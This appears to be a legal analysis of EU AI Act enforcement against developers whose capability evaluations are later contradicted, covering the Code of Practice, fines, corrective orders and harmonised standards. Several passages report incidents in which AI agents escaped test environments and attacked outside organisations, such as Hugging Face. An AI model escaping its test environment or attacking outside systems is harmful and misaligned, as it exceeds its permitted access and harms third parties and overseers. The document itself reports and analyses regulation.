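Signatories must normally have independent external evaluators test the model, as well as testing it themselves. A model is exempt if it is no riskier than a safe reference model. A signatory is also excused if it searches early and still finds no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

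Under the Code, an evaluator is independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. METR might not have met that definition when it reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol, because the agreement behind the review required OpenAI to approve the text. OpenAI could argue that its veto protected only confidential information, which the Code allows developers to protect.

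The AI Office is still working out how to judge evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, describes an online workshop in July where experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. Their feedback was positive overall, but they raised concerns and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The office says its views may change as the field develops. Until the office settles on a system, a developer cannot be sure that a favourable result from its chosen evaluator will carry much weight.

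The Code also makes it more likely that later findings will contradict a signatory's results, because it provides for external evaluation after release. Samwald and colleagues expect signatories to give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable versions of a model and to those with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than a safe reference model. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules of conduct, or delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days unless publication would, for example, materially increase the risk.

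### What a signatory must do after release

A signatory has continuing duties for as long as the model is on the market. The Code sets different deadlines depending on what happens:

| Event | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The developer deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines its safety case | Assess the risks again and update the Model Report | Before releasing the change |
| A later finding or a better test method undermines the safety case | Assess the risks again and update the Model Report | Within a "reasonable amount of time" of becoming aware |
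| Six months pass, for a developer's most capable models | Update the Model Report | Every six months, with exceptions |
| The model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Send an initial incident report | 2 days after becoming aware |
| The model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | Send an initial incident report | 5 days after becoming aware |
| The model is involved in a person's death | Send an initial incident report | 10 days after becoming aware |

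Once the signatory has confirmed an updated Model Report, it has five business days to give the AI Office access.

In the hypothetical, the outside testers find the capability before anyone has been harmed, so the incident deadlines do not apply. They probably would apply if a model attacked outside systems during a test, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, because the Code counts cyberattacks among serious breaches. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so developers have one less reason to delay.

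Under one exception, a developer need not send the six-month update if the model's capabilities have not changed since the last one. The developer in the hypothetical might argue that the model is the same as at release and that only the testing has changed. This may excuse it from the routine update, but not from the separate duty to update when a finding undermines the safety case.

The Code also requires every Model Report to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification for releasing the model would no longer hold. For example, a developer could write that it would reconsider its justification if a test with ten times the budget found a capability that its own tests had not. If such a test did so, there would be little left to dispute, because the developer had named the condition itself.

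### When "state of the art" is judged

The Code's wording does not support the AI Office judging tests by the methods available at the time of an investigation, a standard that almost every old test would eventually fail. It also does not support looking only at the date of the original test, which could let a developer rely on an outdated result for years.

Signatories commit to "conduct" state-of-the-art evaluations, which suggests that an evaluation is judged against the methods available when it is carried out. The Code also lists a material improvement in evaluation methods as a ground for updating the Model Report. The update must rest on a new full risk assessment, which has to meet the state of the art at its own date. A better method can therefore oblige the developer to test again, but it doesn't turn the original test into a breach.

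A new technique creates this duty only if the improvement is material and the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its safety case has been seriously weakened. For example, a new scaffold that raises hacking scores by 2% could matter a great deal for a model just below the level of concern, but would hardly matter for one far below it.

This arrangement lets the Code keep up with new methods without constant redrafting. The drafting chairs still wanted regular reviews (for example, every two years), emergency updates in very rare cases, and ongoing guidance from the AI Office. Such guidance would be especially helpful on the meaning of "state of the art", since a developer and the office may disagree in good faith about whether a technique published last month already qualifies.

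### If the developer used the best method of the day

Suppose the developer tested with several budgets, each at least matching what relevant criminal groups could spend. It checked its procedure on a control model, brought in qualified outside evaluators and left a sensible safety margin. The later testers found the capability using a technique invented four months after release.

This developer followed the Code when it released the model. Appendix 3.2 requires it to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, which even the best available methods cannot eliminate. The later finding is evidence that the safety margin was too small, but the margin could still have been reasonable at release. The AI Office would have to show what the developer should have known at that time.

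The Commission could still disagree, because adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. It might argue that the developer chose an unrealistic risk scenario and so matched its tests to the wrong group of misusers. The Code leaves that choice largely to the developer, so following its steps cannot prove that the choice was right. The Act's penalty rules separately determine whether the developer's good faith would lower a fine.

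Once a developer learns that later tests contradict its results, it must reassess the risk. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the Code requires the developer to add safeguards and, where necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer could hardly use the Code as a defence against a corrective order, because the Code may require the same measures.

### If the developer skipped a known better method

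Now suppose researchers had already shown that larger budgets reveal more hacking ability, and the developer used a small budget to save money. The original hypothetical is close to this case.

On these facts, the developer probably did not follow the Code. Appendix 3.2 lists extra computing during the test as an elicitation technique, and the rules on resources call for budgets that allow long and repeated runs. A developer that breached the elicitation rules cannot rely on having followed the Code's testing requirements. It would have to show by other means that it met the Act's own requirement of state-of-the-art evaluation, which would be difficult with the same test results.

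The developer could answer that the more expensive test was disproportionate, because extra spending often produces nothing, as with most of Epoch AI's further attempts at the Erdős problems. This argument is stronger for a model that scored far below the level of concern, and for a method that no likely misuser could afford. It is weak where the capability could help someone attack a power grid and the extra computing would have cost a few thousand dollars.

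A developer could also say that the method was too new. The Code's definition of the state of the art gives developers no grace period, so a technique published the week before release might count as state of the art if the definition is read literally. A reasonable authority would probably allow some time to learn of a technique and try it, especially if the external evaluators had not used it either.

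The outcome may depend on the developer's records. Signatories have to keep track of their key decisions and their reasons for relying on a particular state-of-the-art method. If the records show that scores levelled off as the developer raised the budget, stopping there looks sensible, but if scores were still rising when it stopped, the records help to prove the breach.

The Code includes no step at which the AI Office approves a Model Report before release. If a developer argues that it described its budget in the report and the office did not object, that does not mean the office accepted the method.

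### If the developer ignored the later finding

A developer may have tested its model thoroughly before release but done nothing when outside testers sent it their results. It followed the Code at release but stopped following it when it failed to reassess the model. The original testing does not excuse that failure, and it becomes a weaker defence the longer the model stays on the market with safeguards meant for a less capable one.

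Later tests can be wrong, so the developer does not have to accept every alarming result. If it repeats the test, finds a scoring error and records its reasoning, it has not ignored the finding. But it cannot wait for certainty, because the duty to update begins when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its safety case no longer holds.

The Code gives a developer a "reasonable amount of time" to act on a finding when there has been no incident, but it doesn't specify a number of days. Taking a few weeks to reproduce an expensive test seems defensible, but waiting for the next routine update could be too slow if the capability is dangerous and easy to elicit. Without a fixed deadline, a reluctant developer has room to delay, which the AI Office could reduce by issuing guidance.

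A developer also cannot avoid the duty by deliberately remaining unaware of findings. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to monitor their models after release. Possible sources include user feedback, public forums and contact with researchers. A company that closed its reporting channels and refused access to evaluators would break those rules regardless of the finding itself.

The developer may also need the version of the model it first released to contest a finding properly. The Code requires the developer to keep a detailed description of its evaluations and their results for at least ten years after release, but does not list the model itself among the records to keep.

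## EU fines when the Commission's own tests disagree

When outside testers contradict a developer's results, the European Commission can demand information, test the model itself, order changes and impose a fine. Only the fine depends on whether the developer was at fault. Careful testing under the Code of Practice therefore protects a developer much better against a fine than against the other measures.

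| Step | What the Commission needs | Must the developer be at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | A need for the information to assess compliance | No |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | No |
| Interim measures | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | No |
| Mitigation measures (Article 93) | Serious and substantiated concern after its own evaluation | No |
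| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | A measure that is necessary and appropriate | No |
| Fine (Article 101) | An infringement, and a hearing for the developer | Yes |

### How the Commission would test the model

The Commission would probably begin by asking the developer how it had tested. Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, it can demand the developer's documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. In the hypothetical, it would want the logs of the original test, the reasons for the fixed budget and the results of any control test. It may hold informal talks before making any such demand. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for when those dialogues are not sufficient.

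*Article 92* allows the AI Office, after consulting the AI Board, to evaluate a model if the developer's information is insufficient. The office can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The outside testers could therefore try to persuade the panel to raise an alert, even if the developer had answered every question.

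Ordinary customer access would be a poor way to check a negative result, because the public version of a model may refuse dangerous tasks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for much deeper access, including to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running, and its access may match that of the developer's own employees.

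The Commission may also set a minimum speed and throughput (the amount of work the model processes in a given time). In the hypothetical, the outside testers found the capability by using more computing. Without these minimums, a developer could make their test impossible to repeat by offering a slow connection. The implementing regulation does not specify who pays for the computing.

Under Article 2 of the implementing regulation, the Commission can require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access during a test. This keeps the test tasks secret, so the developer can't prepare a model for them. It also leaves the developer without its own record of runs it may later have to contest.

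Independent experts can run the evaluation for the Commission. The Commission must consider shared ownership, management and staff when it judges their independence, as well as any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically rule out an expert, but an evaluator such as METR, which reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement with OpenAI, could expect questions about that agreement. The developer can send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert.

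Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation expressly mentions older versions of a model. If only the current version is still available, a positive result could support a corrective order but would be much weaker evidence that the original test was inadequate.

### Corrective orders without proof of fault

Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a developer add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Article does not require intention, negligence or even an infringement. The request works as an order, because Article 101 allows a fine if the developer intentionally or negligently fails to comply.

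The Commission can request added safeguards on systemic-risk grounds only if its own evaluation gives rise to serious and substantiated concern, so the outside testers' finding is not enough. If the AI Office repeated the test with the larger budget and did not find the capability, it would have no basis for demanding such safeguards, however alarming the published result. Restriction, withdrawal and recall are the harshest measures but have the loosest condition, since they only have to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would still find it hard to show that a recall was necessary if it had not tested the model.

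Article 93 also lets the Commission require a developer to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it does not list Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. The Commission may therefore have no straightforward way to order a developer to repeat an inadequate evaluation. It would have to present the repeat as a mitigation measure or run the test itself.

If the Commission confirms the hacking capability in the hypothetical, the developer's careful test is no defence to an order, but the developer's record may still affect which measure the Commission chooses. A developer that monitors use closely and can quickly block dangerous requests has a good argument that extra safeguards would be enough.

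The developer can also offer commitments in a structured dialogue, a formal discussion with the AI Office. The Commission may make those commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. It is unclear whether this always rules out a fine for earlier conduct. Article 101 requires the Commission to take such commitments into account when it sets a fine, so the drafters evidently thought a fine could sometimes follow.

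In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens proceedings for a fine. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. The Commission must find that the evidence at first sight points to a breach (a prima facie finding of infringement). The Code is more useful to the developer here than under Article 93, because evidence that the developer followed every step makes a breach less apparent, even if the model is dangerous.

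A developer might also challenge the Commission's power to impose interim measures, which Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention. The Commission adopted the implementing regulation under provisions that call for "detailed arrangements" and procedural safeguards, and the developer could argue that a power to take a model off the market is more than a procedural detail. The Commission could answer that the Act already allows restriction and withdrawal, so the regulation only sets out when it may act early.

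### The developer's reply to preliminary findings

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it reply. Under Article 7 of the implementing regulation, the developer has at least 21 days to do so. Its written observations are limited to 50 pages, excluding purely evidential annexes of proportionate length.

Three weeks is short for a dispute about testing. The Code of Practice treats 20 business days, about four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations, so a developer given only the minimum three weeks could have less time to repeat the Commission's test than the Code normally allows for an evaluation. The developer can ask for an extension, but it must give reasons before the deadline, and the Commission may refuse if the delay would harm the investigation.

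The developer can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document those findings mention, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the fuller file, and they may not pass its contents to the developer. The right of access does not cover the Commission's internal documents.

These rules could make it hard for the developer to check for a scoring error. Suppose the Commission's findings mention a summary report but not the individual runs. If the Commission treated the logs of those runs as internal documents, the developer could not see them, and it could not reconstruct them because its own logging would have been switched off. A court might well consider this unfair. The Commission could avoid the problem by citing the full logs in its findings.

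### What remains of the case against a careful developer

*Article 101* allows a fine only if the Commission finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, a limit that also applies to fines under EU data protection law. Four kinds of conduct can lead to a fine:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the AI Act
- ignoring a request for information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers
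- failing to carry out a measure under Article 93
- failing to give access for an evaluation under Article 92

To fine a developer over its original test, the Commission therefore has to prove both an infringement and fault. The infringement might be an evaluation that fell short of the state of the art. Article 101 does not define negligence, but under the word's ordinary meaning the Commission would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A later positive result proves neither, because it shows what the model can do, not how well the developer tested it.

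The Commission could argue that a developer infringed the Act even if it tried several budgets, checked its procedure on a control model and left a sensible safety margin. Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as test for them, and this developer released a dangerous model with safeguards that were too weak. On that view, a reasonable judgement can be an infringement if it turns out to be wrong. But a developer that took reasonable care was not negligent, so the Commission could not fine it for that judgement.

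Careful compliance with the Code can thus be a complete defence to a fine, rather than only a mitigating factor. The defence depends on the care the developer took, not on whether it signed the Code, so a non-signatory such as Meta could use it too if it had tested equally well.

The Commission would have to look for a specific failure of care. The developer might have assumed that only amateurs would misuse the model, or stopped testing while scores were still rising. Or it might have tested well but ignored the later finding, in which case the fine would be for failing to act after release.

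The Commission must also prove fault before it fines a developer for a misleading reply, such as an unqualified statement that the model lacks a capability. But a company that knows the limits of its own test has little excuse for leaving them out of its reply.

If the developer skipped a larger test to save money, the question is whether it acted negligently or intentionally. The Commission could argue that it acted intentionally if internal messages showed that staff expected the larger test to put the model's results above the level of concern. The Commission could demand such messages under Article 91 or learn of them through the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

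### Whether broken commitments count against a signatory

Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account commitments made in codes of practice when it sets a fine. The text does not specify whether these commitments should lower or raise the fine.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines for developers of general-purpose models are more favourable to those who sign the Code. Under the guidelines, the Commission would focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and it might count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. The Act requires the Commission to consider those commitments but does not guarantee a lower fine.

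There is a good argument that commitments should count only in a developer's favour. Signing is voluntary, and companies would have a reason not to sign if doing so could raise their fines. Article 101 also lists commitments that a developer offers during a structured dialogue, and these would normally help the developer.

A developer that signed the Code and then ignored it should at least lose any reduction in its fine for signing. Article 101 refers to commitments "made" rather than kept, so a literal reading might give some credit for the signature alone. But a fine could hardly be proportionate if it were lower for that developer than for a non-signatory that did the same tests.

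Breaking a commitment in the Code can also help prove fault. By signing, the developer agreed to use testing budgets that allow long and repeated runs, so it cannot easily claim it did not know such budgets were appropriate. If its own staff warned that the budget was too small, the breach looks deliberate. The Commission could then reasonably treat the infringement as more serious, without adding a separate amount to the fine for breaking the Code.

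Fines under Article 101 are for infringements of the Act, so breaking the Code is not enough by itself. A signatory that sent a routine update two weeks late might have broken a commitment without breaching Article 55. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to identify the duty in the Act that the developer failed to meet.

### An illustration with a turnover of €30 billion

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the developer in the hypothetical has a turnover of €30 billion, the ceiling is

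$$0.03 \times €30\ \text{billion} = €900\ \text{million}.$$

Article 101 contains no formula for setting a fine below the ceiling. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate and dissuasive. The directions in the table illustrate how those criteria might apply and are not a forecast.

| Fact | Likely effect on the fine |
|---|---|
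| The developer used the best available methods and reported their limits | No fine, because there was no negligence |
| The better method appeared only after release, and the developer acted on it promptly | Zero or close to it |
| The developer skipped a known test but restricted the model within weeks of the finding | Lower |
| The skipped test was cheap and the capability could help someone attack a power grid | Higher |
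| The developer left the model unchanged for a year after confirming the finding | Higher |
| The developer knew of the capability and told the AI Office that it was absent | Towards €900 million |

Several of these facts can occur together. A developer that carelessly skipped the larger test might first give the Commission a misleading answer but still restrict the model within a month. The quick restriction would shorten the infringement, while the misleading answer could justify a separate fine. Article 101 does not make clear whether the €900 million ceiling would apply to each fine or to their total.

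For a fast-growing company, the ceiling may rise during the investigation. In EU competition law, the "preceding" year is the one before the decision. If the same applies here and the developer's turnover doubles before the decision, the ceiling rises to €1.8 billion, even though the test result is no worse. The ceiling is proportionately higher for developers with a turnover below €500 million, because the €15 million figure applies to them. A company with a turnover of €50 million could in theory have to pay 30% of it.

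The developer can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review the fine. The court may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Reopened cases and limitation periods

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a decision. It may reopen the case under Article 6(2) of the implementing regulation if that decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the systemic risks posed by the model change significantly.

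Suppose the Commission closes the case because its own test did not find the hacking ability, and a third team finds it a year later. The developer could argue that the risk has not changed, because the model always had this ability. The Commission could reply that its decision was based on incomplete information, which can be true even if nobody hid anything. The listed grounds for reopening a case are also only examples. But reopening the case does not prove fault, and a developer that was careful the first time can still use that as a defence.

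The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the developer ran an inadequate test in December 2026, this period would normally end in December 2031. The five years start again if the Commission requests information or access to the model, invites the developer to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. A request in June 2030, for example, would extend the period to June 2035. Further steps could extend it only to December 2036, because the total may not exceed ten years, not counting time when the case is before the Court of Justice.

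For continuing conduct, the five years begin when the conduct ends. The Commission might say that the infringement lasted as long as the developer kept the model on the market without an adequate evaluation. The developer would answer that it ran the test once and finished it in December 2026. The Commission's reading is more convincing for a failure to respond to the later finding, because the developer could have corrected that failure on any day.

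The ten-year limit fits reasonably well with the Code, which requires signatories to keep descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after release. A developer that discarded its records earlier might have to defend an old test without them. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to enforce it, and that period can also be interrupted.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

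The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that a spokesman had confirmed the requests. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, which *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (Boursorama, 2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

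The sources also seem to differ on whether the developers had to answer, but the requests were binding. Article 91 requires model developers to supply the information requested, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. Virkkunen had also said that requests would "become mandatory" in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies need not answer a "simple" request about some AI systems that the AI Office supervises, though they can be fined for a misleading answer. That rule does not apply to requests about models.

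A developer that had not answered would have had one modest argument, which is that Article 91 requires each request to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information but does not mention a warning about fines for giving no answer.

The Commission sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models and copyright questions to about 20, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* (2026). The safety questions covered what access developers give external evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises an interview with her. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on carrying out external evaluations. A company that ignored this guidance would find it harder to claim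 that it had not known what good testing required.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) lists the subjects of the questions, including the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes each company had since made to its risk assessment.

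OpenAI and Anthropic had replied to the Commission's requests for information by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company at that point.

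*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

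The developer in the hypothetical has already released its model, so this objection would be of little use against a corrective order. The developer might raise it against a fine, arguing that the test took place before release. The Commission could avoid that argument by charging the developer with placing the model on the market without an adequate evaluation. That charge would also support the view that the infringement continued after the test.

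None of these cases yet involves an official test that contradicts a signatory's negative result. However, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' statements alone.

### Comments from civil society and industry

Civil-society groups mostly worry that the Commission will only ask questions. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain call for the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing and evaluation results. Without it, the Commission could not tell whether a negative result came from careful or superficial testing.

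Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that researchers and other groups had also urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve" before enforcement began. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind that appeal, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, since only about 35 people worked on enforcement. A Commission official said the office had 34 staff in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget.

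The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, also criticised Europe's "silence" after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The Commission could not yet use its new enforcement powers, but the Act did not prevent it from commenting.

Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour safety standards that industry develops alongside government oversight, because practice changes quickly. A regulator would indeed struggle to keep a detailed list of elicitation methods up to date. But industry practice could also help decide whether a developer was negligent. If developers set the usual testing budget among themselves, a company that spent too little could defend itself by showing that its competitors spent no more.

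## Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Under Article 55(2) of the AI Act, a harmonised standard would replace the Code of Practice and give developers the presumption of conformity that the Code lacks. No such standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet. But the EU has used harmonised standards for other products since the 1980s, and its highest court has ruled in a dispute where tests done long after a sale showed that the product did not meet the standard.

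### How a standard gains legal effect

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), nobody has to comply with a harmonised standard. Three European standards bodies can adopt one, and two of them, CEN and CENELEC, run a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. A standard goes through these steps:

1. The Commission consults the standards bodies and groups that represent, for example, consumers. It then requests the standard, specifying a deadline and what the text must contain.
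2. The standards body has one month to accept or refuse.
3. Technical experts write a draft. The body must help small companies, consumer groups and others to take part, but only representatives of the national standards bodies may vote on adopting the text.
4. The Commission and the standards body check the text against the request. For AI standards, the European Commission says that it also reviews whether the text accurately reflects the AI Act.
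5. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements that it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal. If CEN had adopted a testing standard but the Commission had not yet cited it there, a developer that followed the standard would probably be worse off than one that followed the Code, which the Commission has declared adequate.

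### What an authority must presume

Under Article 40(1) of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, authorities must presume that general-purpose models and high-risk AI systems that conform to cited standards meet the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover" them. High-risk systems are those for sensitive uses such as hiring or running critical infrastructure.

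A standard on testing for dangerous capabilities would give a developer a presumption that it had evaluated its model properly, but not that it had reduced the risks, secured its servers or reported incidents, all of which Article 55 also requires.

EN 18286, the first AI standard that the European Commission has cited, covers quality management, meaning how a company organises, checks and documents its work. On a strict reading of the Act, a company that follows the standard may get no presumption of conformity for quality management. That duty is in Article 17, in Section 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. For those systems, Article 40(1) mentions only the requirements in Section 2, and the Commission's request for AI standards likewise links the presumption to Articles 9 to 15, all in Section 2. The legislators probably did not intend to leave out quality management. The version of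 the article in *Article 40 harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* includes a paragraph from the 2026 Omnibus that refers to a presumption for Sections 2 and 3 together.

To use the presumption, a developer would first have to show that it followed the standard, which in the hypothetical would require the logs, the budget settings and the scoring records. The authority would then have to produce evidence to the contrary. Article 40 does not specify how strong that evidence must be, or who wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

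The presumption makes less difference than it seems to when the Commission seeks a fine, because the Commission must prove an infringement and fault with or without it. It helps more when the developer would otherwise have to demonstrate compliance, because the developer can cite the standard instead.

### Ways round the presumption

An authority can most simply defeat the presumption by showing that the developer did not follow the standard. If the standard called for ten runs per task and the developer logged only six, the Commission need not discuss the model's capability. Article 40 also applies to parts of standards, so a developer that neglected one part should keep the presumption for duties that the other parts cover.

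An authority can also accept that the developer followed the standard but argue that the standard does not cover the disputed duty. In the hypothetical, the Commission could accept the test and argue that the developer released a dangerous model with weak safeguards. The outcome would then depend on the standard's scope. If it covers only tests of a single model working alone, it gives no presumption of conformity for hundreds of copies working together.

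The third route is to object to the standard itself. Under Article 11 of the European Union regulation on standards, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. The outside testers in the hypothetical could not object themselves, so they would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do it. After an objection, the European Commission consults a committee or other experts and decides whether to keep the standard's reference in the Official Journal, restrict it or withdraw it. It can also ask the standards body to revise the standard. The Commission's *Notification system* page lists its decisions on such objections.

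Restriction may be the most useful of these outcomes for AI. If later tests showed that a standard's fixed computing budget was too small, the Commission could restrict the reference so that complying with the budget clause no longer gave a presumption of conformity, while complying with the rest of the standard still did.

Article 11 does not specify how a restriction or withdrawal affects companies that relied on the standard earlier. A developer that tested its model while the reference was in force has a good argument that the change should apply only to later conduct, because it would be harsh to punish a company for trusting a standard that the Commission had reviewed and cited. But the developer could not keep using the same test for its next model.

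It is less clear whether an authority can rebut the presumption directly. Suppose the developer followed a standard that covers the disputed requirement, and nobody has objected to the standard. The Commission might still want to use a different test to prove that the requirement was not met. If no such evidence could count, the presumption would amount to deemed compliance, which protects the developer more than the word "presumed" suggests. The Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice a version of this question in a case about building stone, but the Court of Justice did not answer it.

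### High-risk systems that comply but are dangerous

For high-risk AI systems, the Act expressly allows corrective action even without a breach. Suppose an electricity company manages its grid with a system built on the model in the hypothetical. The system meets every requirement and cited standard, but the later finding shows that the underlying model can break into computer networks unaided.

*Article 82* (European Commission online edition) covers AI systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. A national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale, evaluates the system and consults the public authority responsible for fundamental rights. If it finds such a risk, it must require the company responsible to take all appropriate measures to remove it, and it may set a deadline.

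The company must correct all the affected systems it has made available across the EU. The member state must immediately inform the Commission and the other member states. The Commission consults the countries and companies concerned, decides whether the measure is justified, and can propose other measures.

Article 82 sets no fine. The authority has found that the system complies with the Act's requirements, so there is no breach of them to punish. A company that ignored the authority's demand for corrective action would be in breach, because Article 82 obliges it to take that action.

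The article covers only high-risk systems. The Commission would have to use Article 93 to act against the general-purpose model itself, and Article 93 does not require a breach either. Compliance with a standard does not prevent action under either article.

### AI standards at the end of 2026

The work on AI standards is late. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The package included a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The two bodies wanted the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

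In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first published standard supporting the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. EN 18286 appears to be the only AI standard cited in the Official Journal so far.

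The delay led the EU to change the law. Recital 2 of the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the duties for high-risk uses such as employment and critical infrastructure will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in other regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until these duties apply, companies have little need for a presumption of conformity for high-risk systems.

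Developers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standard to follow, although their duties already apply. The Commission had apparently not requested one by May 2026, and there is no sign that it did later that year. Its existing request concerns high-risk systems. EN 18286, which is written for organisations that provide AI systems, was also cited in a decision on standards for high-risk systems. A developer of a general-purpose model could follow EN 18286 as good practice, but should not expect a presumption of conformity for its capability tests.

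The Commission can also adopt its own common specifications where harmonised standards are missing. According to Springlex's *Article 41 Common specifications* (2024), these can cover the duties for general-purpose models. But the Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard for the same duties.

Who writes the standards is also disputed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness about how the standards bodies develop AI standards. A document from the Ombudsman describes a meeting in January 2025 at which a complainant's representatives asked the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21. These concerns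 would be serious for a standard on capability tests. If developers' employees chose the computing budget for a test and outsiders could not see why they chose it, the Commission would have to presume compliance from a test that the developers had largely designed for themselves.

### Pyrite under a youth centre in Dublin

The Irish building case began with a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin. Its floors had to rest on 225 mm of compacted crushed stone, which Irish Asphalt supplied to the builder, James Elliott Construction. EU Law Radar's *Case C-613/14, James Elliott Construction* dates the building to 2005. After it was completed, cracks in the floors and ceilings made it unusable. The builder accepted responsibility, carried out repairs costing €1.5 million, and in June 2008 claimed compensation from Irish Asphalt.

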